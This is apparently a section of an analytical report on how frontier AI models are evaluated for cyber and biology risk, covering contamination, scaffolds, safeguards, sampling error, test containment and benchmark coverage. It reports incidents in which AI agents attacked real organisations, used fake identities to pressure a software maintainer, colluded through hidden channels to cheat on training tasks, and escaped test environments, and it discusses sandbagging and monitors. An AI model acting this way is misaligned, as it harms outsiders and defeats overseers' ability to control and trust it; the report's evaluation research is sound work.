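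As with DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2's lower score on a private software test is only weak evidence of contamination. It scored 75.3% on SWE-Bench Verified and 41.7% on CAISI's private PortBench, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% and 60.7%. Both models' odds of success fell by almost the same factor, to a little under a quarter of their odds on the public test. GPT-5.5 lost only three points, but it may be better at the kind of work PortBench tests.

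Models with internet access can also find answers during a test. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 difficult questions from dozens of subjects, and some websites discuss them. When Anthropic lets a model search the web during this exam, it blocks those sites, has another model review every transcript, and marks an answer wrong if the model took it from such a source. It also restricts the model to addresses that have already appeared in its search results or on pages it has read. Internal tests had shown that a model with a less restricted tool could use web services to run its own code outside the test environment.

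Known solutions are a particular problem in cybersecurity because many benchmarks use real flaws, and researchers often publish exploits for them. Paubox's *AI safety institute discloses cases of models acting without authorization* (2026) reports that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were attempting ExploitGym and had identified the company as a likely source of information about the benchmark. A high score obtained that way would show that a model could break into a company, but not that it could write the exploits the test requires.

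Whether looking up a solution counts as cheating depends on what the score is meant to show. Real attackers use published exploits, so a test of whether a model can break into systems with missing security updates should allow them, but a test of whether it can discover new flaws should not.

### Token budgets, prompts and scaffolds

UK AISI measures time horizons with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, one-fortieth of the 100 million that Kimi K3 could use on a simulated company network. Time horizons are therefore a poor guide to what a well-funded attacker could do.

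Token budgets are also hard to compare because evaluators count tokens differently. CAISI counts each token a model writes in full, each new token it reads at 23%, and adds 2% of everything it reads, including text it has read before. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps, and at each step it writes 500 tokens, receives 1,500 new ones and rereads the whole record. It will read about 40 million tokens, but the run counts as just under one million under CAISI's method. A limit of 2.5 million could therefore be looser than CAISI's limit of one million, or much tighter if the evaluator counts rereading in full.

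Small changes to a prompt can shift scores by more than the differences between models. Z.ai's prompt raised GLM-5.2's mathematics scores by 5 to 10%, while the five models that CAISI compared were within four points of one another on each of the three mathematics benchmarks. Without the prompt, GLM-5.2 would probably have come last on all three, and a reader might have mistaken a formatting problem for a weakness in mathematics.

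A model can also score below its ability because it stops too early. On ExploitBench, Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 once without interruption and once with software that told it to keep trying whenever it stopped early. The average number of achievements rose from 11.8 to 12.6 out of 16, apparently because the model had been abandoning some exploits that it could have taken further.

Scaffolds and tools can have much larger effects. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues found up to 2.6-fold differences in their attack-and-defence contests, depending on how well the scaffold suited the model. They work for Alias Robotics and used a scaffold from their own earlier research, so they have an interest in showing that scaffolds matter, but results in other fields are similar. On a benchmark of specialised charts, Fable 5.1 scored 43% when it could only look at the image and 86% when it could also crop the image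 and run code.

Evaluators can give every model the same scaffold or look for the best one for each. A common scaffold makes the comparison more even, though it may still suit one model better than another. Using the best scaffold for each model gives a better estimate of what it can do, but the ranking may then partly reflect how much effort evaluators put into each scaffold. CAISI used one standard scaffold for its agent tests and notes that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, scaffolds and token budgets.

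Differences in test setup often change models' scores more than their rankings. On DRACO, a benchmark of research reports, changing the AI model used as the grader can move scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the order of the systems, according to the benchmark's designers. If a harsh grader or a small budget affects all the models about equally, it matters little when comparing them. It matters more when judging whether one model has passed a fixed level of danger, because that depends on the score itself.

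### Refusals, and one model with two scores

Suppose a model can solve 80% of the tasks in a suite, but its safeguards block half of all the tasks regardless of difficulty. If refusals count as failures, it will score 40%, which is accurate for the model with its safeguards but only half of what the model can do without them.

This is why CAISI switches off US models' system-level safeguards when it measures capability and leaves them on when it tests the product. In its product tests, it used ten ExploitBench tasks and counted how many messages a model completed before it refused or a filter blocked it, up to 300. This count shows how far a user would get, which a pass-or-fail score would not.

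Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 make the effect of safeguards unusually easy to see because they are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which has safeguards against dangerous biology and cyber requests. Some of these are relaxed in Mythos 5.1, which is for vetted users. In Fable 5.1, a detector checks the model's internal activity for signs of cyber use, and a second AI model helps decide whether to block the exchange. If it is blocked, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead on most interfaces.

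These safeguards triggered so consistently in cyber tests that Anthropic considers Fable 5.1's performance nearly identical to Opus 4.8's and reports no separate cyber scores for Fable 5.1. The gap between the two configurations is large. When prompted to keep trying, Mythos 5.1 earned about 79% of ExploitBench's 16 achievements. CAISI used similar prompts and measured Opus 4.8 at 38% of the achievements available. Anthropic and CAISI ran the benchmark separately, so the exact difference is uncertain.

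Safeguards can also lower scores on general benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 engineering and science tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The difference is about twice its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Their predecessors showed a gap in the same direction, with Mythos 5 at 45% and Fable 5 at 42%. The tasks include computational biology, and some probably triggered the safeguards.

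The effect of a block on the score depends on the benchmark. Fable 5.1 gets zero for a blocked task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of ordinary computer use. On most of the other benchmarks, an older model finishes the task, so the score partly reflects that model's work. In one set of programming tests with teams of agents, Opus 5 took over at least once in 72% of runs, although it handled under 1% of the turns.

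Such effects can be large enough to reverse a close comparison. On Toolathlon, a set of 108 tasks involving office and business software, Fable 5.1 scored 77.8% with its safeguards on, while its predecessor, Mythos 5, scored 79.3% without them. Safeguards ended four of Fable 5.1's 324 attempts, and Anthropic counted these as failures. If all four had succeeded, Fable 5.1 would have scored 79.0%, almost level with Mythos 5. A general index that includes both configurations should list them as separate entries.

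A model could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 in internal use found no instances of this. But the model is among the best Anthropic has tested at controlling what its written reasoning contains, so the monitoring could have missed some.

### Sampling error

Chance affects even a well-designed test. The test contains only some of the tasks it could have contained, and a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. The standard error is the typical size of the resulting error. If a model attempts n independent tasks and has a probability p of solving each, the standard error is

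√(p(1 − p) / n)

For a model that solves half its tasks, the standard error is about 3 percentage points on the 285 puzzles of CTF-Archive-Diamond and about 18 points on a suite of eight tasks. A model that solves four tasks out of eight could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 16% to 84%. If two models are both near 50% and their errors are independent, their scores need to differ by about 8 points on the 285 puzzles, or 49 points on the eight tasks, before chance is an unlikely explanation. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks, which is practical for exam questions but not for cyber ranges that take months to build.

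Repeated attempts at the same tasks are cheaper, but they measure something narrower. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, published as NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the particular questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on all the similar questions the benchmark could have included.

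In a simple case with n tasks and k attempts at each, the standard error of generalized accuracy is

√(B/n + W/(nk))

B measures how much the model's success rate varies across tasks, and W measures how much its results vary across attempts at the same task. More attempts at each task shrink only the term that contains W. For benchmark accuracy, the B term disappears because the tasks are fixed.

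Suppose a model attempts eight tasks ten times each, always solving four and never solving the others. Its benchmark accuracy is 50% in every run. But the standard error of its generalized accuracy is still about 18 points, because repeating the same eight tasks adds no information about how the model would do on other tasks.

Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, with ten attempts at each of 70 tasks drawn from scientific research. If all 700 attempts had been independent, the standard error would have been about 1.9 points, but Anthropic puts it at 3.5 to 4.5 points for the models it tested. On two-thirds of the tasks, a given model succeeds in either at least 80% or at most 20% of its attempts, so most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks.

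A cyber range is a single task in this sense, however often a model attempts it. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs are strong evidence about Zero Energy, but they give little statistical basis for estimating how many similar networks it could take over. Three attempts on each of four ranges would give a better basis for that estimate, but would require building three more ranges.

Keller and colleagues also recommend generalized linear mixed models, which treat the questions as a sample from a larger population. Like item response theory, they can estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty. The team tested them on 22 AI models and three benchmarks. According to NIST's *New Report*, the mixed models gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy to simpler methods but with smaller margins of error, provided that their assumptions fitted the data.

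Evaluators can use the same methods to decide how to spend their budgets. A group of models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, one about simple data tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. Results on the table task varied more from question to question, so adding questions would do more to reduce the uncertainty. Results on the argument task varied more between attempts at the same question, so extra attempts would help more there.

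NIST also found that the question writers' difficulty ratings for the science questions in GPQA-Diamond were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for models. A label such as "expert" may therefore be a poor guide to what a correct answer shows about a model.

Larger samples don't correct for contamination, refusals or a poor scaffold. CAISI's 2.9-point margin of error for GLM-5.2's score on security puzzles accounts only for chance variation, and a different scaffold or token budget could change the score by more than that.

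### Containing models during tests

Evaluators have often given models as much freedom as an attacker would, to find out what an attacker could do with them. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in July that tested seven models on two cyber ranges. The institute had switched off the developers' cyber filters and allowed open internet access so that the agents could download tools. In ten of the runs, agents acted against real people or organisations.

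Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions UK AISI recorded, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. None of the agents had broken out of the test environment, because UK AISI had given them internet access.

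The incident also exposed problems with the test as a measurement. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt misled the agent into believing that it could not solve the task within the rules, so failure in those runs is poor evidence of a lack of skill. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. The runs were therefore not independent, which violates an assumption of the usual formula for the standard error.

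UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that by October 1 the institute had tightened its controls on internet access, started monitoring evaluations as they run and reassessed how it designs them. It could then resume most of its testing. Internet access used to be the default on cyber ranges, but staff must now justify it for a test. *Securing AI testing environments* (Australian government, November 2026) also advises testers to use login credentials that expire quickly and to rehearse emergency shutdowns. It warns against relying only on prompts or a model's own safeguards, which testers often switch off for capability tests.

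These restrictions make tests less realistic. Real attackers can download new tools, read about newly disclosed flaws and deceive employees. A model barred from doing these things in a test may fail where an attacker using it would succeed.

Evaluators can avoid some of the loss by providing approved copies of common tools. Anthropic did something similar on a biology benchmark, limiting the model to software from an internal collection and a short list of websites, and scores changed no more than chance would explain. Cyberattacks probably depend more on the open internet, and software can't replace a real person whom an attacker might deceive.

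If a live monitor stops a run, counting the run as a failure may understate the model's ability, but excluding stopped runs may remove those in which the model was most resourceful. Reporting them separately avoids both errors. Monitoring can also make results more valid, because a monitor that detects attacks on outsiders can detect when a model looks up the answer.

A model may still be able to tell that it is being tested when it is isolated. In a separate experiment, UK AISI blocked an agent's access to outside networks, except for connections to the language models it ran on, and asked it to explore its surroundings. The agent found the institute's name in network settings and security certificates, and worked out the operator's full name. A model that recognises a test may behave differently, which matters most for tests of what a model tends to do. Even in July, when the agents were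 on the real internet, UK AISI could not establish how far they believed they were in a fictional scenario.

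## Which abilities and risks do the tests leave out?

Contamination, refusals and tight token budgets can make a score a poor measure of the ability a test targets. Even if every score is accurate, a set of tests can have low coverage, meaning that it examines only a small share of the relevant abilities or risks. An accurate test of how well a model exploits browser flaws, for example, does not measure how well it writes fraudulent emails. Measuring coverage also requires a list of what is relevant, so people with different lists can disagree about what the same tests leave out.

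### What six common benchmarks covered

The European Union's Code of Practice, which describes how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, lists 13 capabilities and nine propensities (things a model tends to do) that could contribute to severe, large-scale harm. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) checked six benchmarks against this list in *Bench-2-CoP*.

They reviewed the public documents of five leading developers to see which benchmarks appeared most often, and kept five of them. MMLU has exam questions from 57 subjects, Big Bench Hard and CommonsenseQA test reasoning, TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, and BBQ tests for social bias. The team added Humanity's Last Exam to see whether a newer set would do better. The six contain 194,955 questions, far too many to label by hand. The researchers therefore labelled 597 themselves, tried three language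 models on the same questions, and had the one that agreed with them best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label the whole collection. These are its counts for nine of the 13 capabilities:

| Capability in the EU code | Questions |
|---|---|
| Processing images, sound and other media | 9,502 |
| Long-term planning | 851 |
| Manipulation, persuasion and deception | 642 |
| Offensive cyber | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 17 |
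| Acting autonomously | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying or improving itself | 0 |
| AI research and development | 0 |

Even the largest count is misleading, because most of those questions describe a picture or diagram in words instead of showing the model an image. The team also found more than 100,000 questions on the tendency to make things up, mainly because it counted a wrong answer to any factual question as evidence of it.

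The small counts are uncertain. A sample of 597 questions would probably include none of the 31 on offensive cyber, so Gemini's good agreement with the researchers does not show that it can identify such questions. The true number of offensive cyber questions could be several times higher. But even a few hundred exam-style questions would test only a model's knowledge of hacking.

The zero for AI research partly reflects which benchmarks the team chose. The team left out coding and mathematics tests because it judged them to have little direct relevance to safety, although AI research involves a lot of programming. It also excluded the confidential tests that developers commission from outside organisations. The study therefore shows that some of the most widely publicised benchmarks of 2025 provided almost no evidence about these risks, but it does not rule out that other tests covered them.

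### How newer general suites differ

All six benchmarks consist of questions with graded answers. Current general suites also include tasks in which a model uses tools and works in steps. CAISI's suite for DeepSeek V4 Pro included solving hacking puzzles, repairing real software and rewriting programs in another language, so it tested offensive cyber ability directly and gave some evidence about the programming side of AI research. However, none of its nine benchmarks tested persuasion, self-replication or the ability to evade oversight.

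Evaluators test some of these abilities separately. UK AISI uses simplified self-replication and AI research tasks. Success rates on the self-replication tasks rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. UK AISI also found that models can sometimes underperform on purpose when told to, though by late 2025 it had no evidence of a model trying this spontaneously. A general score would not show either result.

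### Choosing cyber tests from real attacks

A suite devoted to one field can also have large gaps. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with public reports of major incidents, to decide what a cyber suite should contain. They selected attack patterns that were common, did serious damage and seemed likely to become easier with AI.

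The study counts seven patterns, although its main text describes only six:

- phishing, which tricks people into giving access or information
- malware, or malicious software
- denial of service, which overwhelms a system so that nobody can use it
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communications
- SQL injection, which slips database commands into a website's input
- zero-day attacks, which use flaws the defenders don't know about

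The team then divided attacks into seven stages, from scouting the target to the final theft or damage, and looked for bottlenecks, the stages that took human attackers the most time, effort or expertise. If AI made one of these stages easy, the whole attack could become more common, whereas help with a stage that was already easy would change little. The team and outside partners wrote 50 new challenges aimed at the bottlenecks. The team compares its set of attacks to the basket of goods that economists use to measure inflation and must update as people's habits change.

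Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, now a very old model, which solved 12 of the 50 challenges. It solved 40% of those on operational security, which includes avoiding detection and hiding traces, but only about 6% of those on exploiting vulnerabilities. A suite of only exploitation tasks would have missed what the model did best. However, they note that the operational security tasks did not usually need long sequences of exact commands, so the gap may exaggerate the difference in skill.

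This method has gaps too. The recorded attempts include only what attackers tried with the models of the time and Google's analysts noticed. The challenges also don't cover all the patterns on the list. Phishing comes first, but every challenge requires the model to recover a hidden string by typing commands, and none of the paper's 32 representative examples involves deceiving a person. Still, such an omission is easy to see when the challenges start from a list of real attacks, and would not be visible in a collection of puzzles without one.

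### Gaps in current cyber suites

Most benchmarks of exploit development give the model a flaw, so they don't test whether it could have found one. Evaluators can instead count the flaws a model finds in real software, but Irregular points out that a flaw may not make an attack possible. The system may never run the faulty code, the attacker's input may not reach it, or the flaw may not lead to anything the attacker wants. Irregular's benchmark of real systems avoids this problem because a model succeeds only if it reaches a set objective. The benchmark labels challenges with known flaws separately.

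Some tests also leave out active defenders. UK AISI's early ranges had none, so it could not say for sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. Zero Energy lacks them too. Some networks in *AgentCyberRange* have an AI agent that plays the defender and reacts to suspicious activity, such as repeated failed logins, so the attacking model has to balance speed against stealth. Other machines restart during the task, and a model loses its access if it has not arranged a way back in.

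*CyberPersistBench* (2026) focuses on keeping access after a break-in. Its defences are standard security controls and planned disruptions, which do not adapt to what the attacker does. Even with a defender that adapts, the result would depend on that defender's skill, so it might not apply to a company with a better security team or none.

Tests that don't measure stealth can hide uneven progress. In Irregular's tests, for example, GPT-6 Astra beat its predecessor at exploitation but was hardly better at avoiding detection. A cyber range that nobody monitors for attacks would show only the improvement in exploitation.

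Omissions from a test can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. A test without defenders overstates the danger to a well-run company. Leaving out people to deceive may have the opposite effect, because phishing is one of the most common ways into a real network. Nobody has measured how far these errors cancel out.

Cyber suites also measure little defensive work, which matters because the same skill can help both attackers and defenders. When UK AISI used several frontier models to look for weaknesses in a copy of its own cloud systems, all of them found something worth fixing. Fixing weaknesses is a separate skill from finding them. According to CSIS, AI systems in a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA found 18 previously unknown flaws and produced 11 patches. AI can also help investigate attacks. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the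 company used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours rather than days. An exploit score measures neither patching nor investigation, so two models with the same score could have different effects on the balance between attackers and defenders.

The last gap is between technical success and harm. Musheno, writing for CSIS, argues that the danger depends partly on what an attacker already has, which a test of the model alone leaves out. For example, UK AISI's ranges start with the model already inside the network. That is realistic for a criminal group that has bought stolen passwords, but a group without them would first have to get in.

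Studies in which people work with a model cover part of this gap. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* recommends making such studies a standard part of cyber assessments and measuring bottleneck tasks, where a little extra help could quickly lead to more successful attacks. Google built its challenges around bottlenecks for a similar reason.

### Why biology has a different coverage problem

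A cyber test can be a small version of a real attack, since both take place on computers. A written biology test leaves out laboratory work, and results on the test can differ widely from results in the laboratory.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked on biology questions and coding problems on a computer. Access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt tasks that together model producing a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, and the other only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

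AI may still have helped. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and a later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical one, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. But the result was well below the predictions of experts and experienced forecasters, who had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group to finish.

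The fourfold and 1.4-fold figures are not directly comparable because they come from different tasks, and one is a ratio of odds while the other is a ratio of success rates. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against such comparisons in general and recommends separate measurements of finding information, planning experiments, troubleshooting, physical work and recovering from failure.

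One explanation for the poor laboratory results is a lack of tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by doing something rather than reading about it. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reanalyses the trial by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, and finds that wrong advice also mattered. In one task, participants had to choose pieces of DNA and join them. The original analysis found that 56 people in the AI group had requested the right pieces but only 12 completed the task, which suggested that most of them lacked laboratory skill.

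Participants' notebooks showed that many had requested several pieces, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used pieces and a method that could have worked. Twelve of 29 is 41%, about twice the 21% implied by the original count. The 41% may be too high for novices in general, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. But choosing the pieces is a problem a model can solve on a computer. The mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice about it, and 2026 models no longer make the same mistakes, so a new trial might find a larger effect.

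*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and argues that inexperience in the laboratory is a weak barrier. The trial neither confirms nor refutes this. Many novices grew cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard, but very few completed the core sequence.

Newer tests come closer to laboratory work but still fall short of it. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes 100 tasks that use raw experimental data, including ambiguous results of the kind published papers tend to leave out. An agent can complete most of the work in *ABC-Bench* (2026) by writing code, which the benchmark's designers call the most important limit on its coverage. The developer Reflection had novices plan the reconstruction of a virus with help from its model Beam. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that this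 trial did not measure laboratory skill or access to materials.

These omissions matter because the hardest stage limits the whole process. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) concludes that large gains in information may barely change the risk while physical stages remain difficult. By the same reasoning, the risk could rise quickly if those stages became easier, even if written test scores stayed the same.

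Laboratory trials are not much more expensive than written benchmarks, but they are slow. According to a post by one of the trial's researchers, published by METR (2026), the trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology benchmarks. It took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out during that time. It directly addressed only one threat, a novice using AI to do laboratory work. A trial of whether AI helps a team of experts design something new would be harder to run, and success would be harder to define.

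### Risks that nobody has listed

Adding a test suite for each known risk improves coverage of those risks, but it can't show that the list of risks is complete, because nobody builds a suite for a risk they haven't thought of.

A broad capability profile might still provide a warning. Abilities tend to rise together, and Moonshot's experiment with Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that most of that model's new hacking skill came from general training. A model that scores far above the trend on general tests has therefore probably gained abilities that nobody has tested. The general score can't identify them, but it gives evaluators a reason to test more thoroughly before release. Evaluators need to compare the score with the trend because nearly every new frontier model beats its predecessors, so a high score alone would trigger a warning for almost all of them.

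The weakness of this argument is that people also choose the general benchmarks. A general score reflects only the abilities its benchmarks test and others that rise with them. Suppose an untested ability has a correlation of 0.5 with the general score, and both follow a bell curve. A model two standard deviations above average on the general score (better than about 98% of models) then has about an 88% chance of being above average in the untested ability. If the correlation is zero, the chance is 50%, and the general score doesn't help predict the ability. Nobody can measure the correlation for an ability they haven't identified.

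General and domain-specific suites may also miss the same abilities. Designers of both prefer tasks they can grade reliably, so abilities that are hard to grade, such as gaining someone's trust over several months, are likely to be missing from both. The benchmarks that Prandi and colleagues examined covered dozens of academic subjects but had no questions on three of the capabilities the EU had listed. Adding more subjects would not have helped much, because the benchmarks needed other kinds of task.

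Reporting several scores side by side gives evaluators a better chance of noticing an unexpected result. If a model gains 27 points on one of nine equally weighted benchmarks and nothing on the others, its average rises by only three points. The jump is obvious in the separate scores and could lead evaluators to ask what else the model has learned to do.

Some evaluators search for unlisted risks more directly. OpenAI tests whether a model can invent new methods in computational biology because it thinks open-ended scientific creativity could lead to dangerous research that is "hard to anticipate" (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). It also asked two experts in pandemic science to elicit ideas for biological threats from GPT-6.2 Astra, using minimal prompts and without the model's usual safeguards. They found the model weak at this. Such exercises can reveal dangers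 that no one had listed, but OpenAI still had to choose biology as the field to search.

Incidents can reveal risks that every test has missed, even risks that people had already identified. The EU code lists collusion between AI systems as a concern, yet Prandi and colleagues found no benchmark questions about it. According to a timeline of the Hugging Face break-in cited by CSIS, OpenAI's models had begun coordinating weeks earlier, during training, after the company accidentally gave them impossible tasks. The models used shared infrastructure to find ways to cheat. OpenAI discovered this only when it caused an outage. The company fixed the immediate weaknesses and resumed training, but within days the models had recreated their communication channel, which they later used in the break-in.

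## In what ways can general and cyber results be combined?

General and cyber tests leave out partly different things, so evaluators usually want both. They can combine the results in four ways:

- pool everything, cyber included, into one index
- report a general score and a cyber score side by side
- use a general score as a screen to decide which models get cyber tests
- compare a model's cyber score with the one its general score predicts

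### One pooled index

A pooled index treats hacking as one field among several. Every benchmark adds evidence, so the rating is more precise than one from a few cyber tests. The cost is that strength in one field can make up for weakness in another. In this invented example, the five fields have equal weight:

| Field | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 80% | 70% |
| Science | 80% | 70% |
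| Software engineering | 70% | 65% |
| Abstract reasoning | 70% | 65% |
| Cybersecurity | 50% | 80% |
| Average | 70% | 70% |

Model B has an 80% chance of solving a cyber task and Model A has a 50% chance, but an institute that saw only the average of each model's general and cyber scores would treat the two models alike. Item response theory would not help much if it also summarized each model's results as a single ability score.

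Averaging can hide a difference between real scores in the same way. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 includes results for other models on nine benchmarks in four fields. If each field has equal weight, and each benchmark has equal weight within its field, Mythos Preview averages 82.9% and GPT-5.5 averages 80.2%. Mythos Preview leads by 16.5 points on ExploitBench, but that benchmark has an eighth of the total weight, so the lead adds only about two points to its average. Readers need the separate results to see the full lead.

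Pooling also requires care because benchmarks count success differently. Epoch AI's cyber index includes a set of puzzles for which OpenAI reports whether a model succeeds at least once in 12 attempts. If the attempts were independent, a model with a 10% chance on each would pass about 72% of the time. Epoch AI can combine these scores with single-attempt scores because it estimates a separate difficulty for each benchmark. A plain average would make the model look much better on those puzzles than on tests that allow one attempt.

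### Separate scores side by side

Two separate scores would show Model B's strength immediately, but they are harder to compare with each other because each usually has its own scale. CAISI fits one statistical model to all its results and another to the cyber results, so a model rated 1,000 overall and 1,000 in cyber is not necessarily equally good at both.

Converting the general and cyber ratings into capability lags expresses both in months. But a month's lag is a larger capability gap in a field that moves faster. Suppose a model is six months behind the frontier in two fields, and the frontier's odds of solving a typical task double each year in one field and rise eightfold each year in the other. The leading model's odds would then be 1.4 times the lagging model's in the slower field and 2.8 times in the faster one.

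Reporting more scores also produces more false alarms. If an evaluator reports scores in ten fields and each score has a 5% chance of looking alarming by accident, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will. An unexpectedly high score is a good reason to run a second test in that field before drawing conclusions.

A separate cyber score can also hide differences within cybersecurity. Of the roughly fifteen benchmarks in Epoch AI's June analysis, only Microsoft's CTI-REALM explicitly tests defence, by having models write rules to detect attacks described in intelligence reports. Two models with the same cyber score could therefore differ a lot in how useful they are to a defender.

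### A general screen before targeted tests

Cyber ranges are expensive, so an institute might run them only on models that do well on cheaper general tests. Suppose a general screen flags 90% of dangerous models and a targeted cyber test flags 95%. The screen also wrongly flags 20% of harmless models, and the targeted test wrongly flags 10%. If the tests make their errors independently, the chance that both flag a dangerous model is

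0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, or about 86%

The chance that at least one flags it is

1 − 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.995, or 99.5%

For a harmless model, the chance that both tests raise a false alarm is 0.20 × 0.10, or 2%. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.80 × 0.90, or 28%. The table applies these rates to 200 models, 20 of them dangerous:

| When the institute treats a model as dangerous | Dangerous models caught (of 20) | Harmless models flagged (of 180) | Targeted tests needed |
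|---|---|---|---|
| The general screen flags it | 18 | 36 | 0 |
| The targeted test flags it | 19 | 18 | 200 |
| Both flag it | 17.1 | 3.6 | 54 |
| Either flags it | 19.9 | 50.4 | 146 |

If evaluators use a general score to choose which models get a cyber test, a model is classed as dangerous only when both measures flag it. This saves 146 cyber tests, but a dangerous model that the general score misses never gets one. Even a perfect cyber test therefore couldn't raise the share of dangerous models caught above 90%.

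Such a screen should therefore be lenient, because a false alarm leads to only one extra test, while a dangerous model that the screen misses never gets the targeted test. If the institute lowered the threshold so that the screen flagged 98% of dangerous models and 50% of harmless ones, it would need about 110 targeted tests. The two stages together would catch 93% of the dangerous models and wrongly flag 5% of the harmless ones.

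If evaluators act whenever either test flags a model, they catch nearly every dangerous model, but 50 of the 70 flagged models are harmless. That many false alarms may be acceptable when the response is closer monitoring, though they would make blocking a release hard to defend.

All these figures assume independent errors, and real errors are often correlated. A model that underperforms on purpose may do so on both tests, and an evaluator who uses a poor scaffold for one test may use it for the other. If r is the correlation between the two tests' misses, the chance that both miss a dangerous model is

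0.10 × 0.05 + r × √(0.10 × 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.95)

If the two tests' misses are uncorrelated (r = 0), 0.5% of dangerous models are missed by both. At r = 0.3, the share is about 2.5%, or five times as many. In the worst case, the screen also misses every dangerous model that the targeted test misses. Acting on either flag then catches 95% of dangerous models, which is no better than the targeted test alone.

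Correlation has a mixed effect on the stricter rule, which requires both tests to flag a model. In the same worst case, it catches 90% of dangerous models instead of 86%, because the tests agree more often. But if false alarms overlap as fully, the share of harmless models it flags rises from 2% to 10%, which makes agreement between the tests much weaker evidence that a model is dangerous.

The share of dangerous models a screen catches also depends on which models exist. Suppose a general-score screen catches 90% of dangerous general-purpose models but only 20% of dangerous specialists. If a quarter of dangerous models are specialists, it will catch about 73% overall. Such specialists are plausible. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* mentions Antares, a set of open-weight models from Cisco that search code for vulnerabilities. A short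 set of security puzzles would screen models like these better than a general score would.

Some screens select models by criteria other than their scores. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed frontier models for cyber risk but reportedly does not yet cover open ones. GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but such a screen would exclude it, as would one that selected only models ahead of the general frontier.

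### Comparing a cyber score with its prediction

An evaluator can also ask whether a model hacks better or worse than its general ability suggests. To make such comparisons, Epoch AI puts scores for separate fields on the scale of its general index. For mathematics, it keeps the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes fixed and re-estimates each model's capability from the mathematics results alone. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well at mathematics as expected of a model with a general score of 160.

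The cyber version starts from a new fit that includes the 34 extra cyber benchmarks. It has an advantage over the mathematics version because the general index contains almost no cyber benchmarks. Unusual strength in hacking therefore leaves a model's general score nearly unchanged, and the gap between its cyber and general scores stays mostly intact. Unusual strength in mathematics also raises the general score, which narrows the gap.

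An evaluator still has to decide which gaps matter. Suppose a model has a general score of 155 ± 2 and a cyber score of 162 ± 5. If the errors are independent, the margin on the difference is √(2² + 5²), or about 5.4, so the gap of 7 is probably real. Whether it is unusual depends on the gaps of other models. If those follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 4, about 4% of models would have a gap at least that large in the same direction.

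The gap between a model's cyber and general scores measures how uneven its abilities are, not how dangerous it is. A model that scores 140 in general and 150 in cyber has a gap of +10. One that scores 170 and 165 has a gap of −5 but is much better at hacking. Decisions about cyber risk should therefore depend on the cyber score. The gap is more useful for working out what produced that score, since a large positive gap might come from specialised training or from contamination of the cyber tests.

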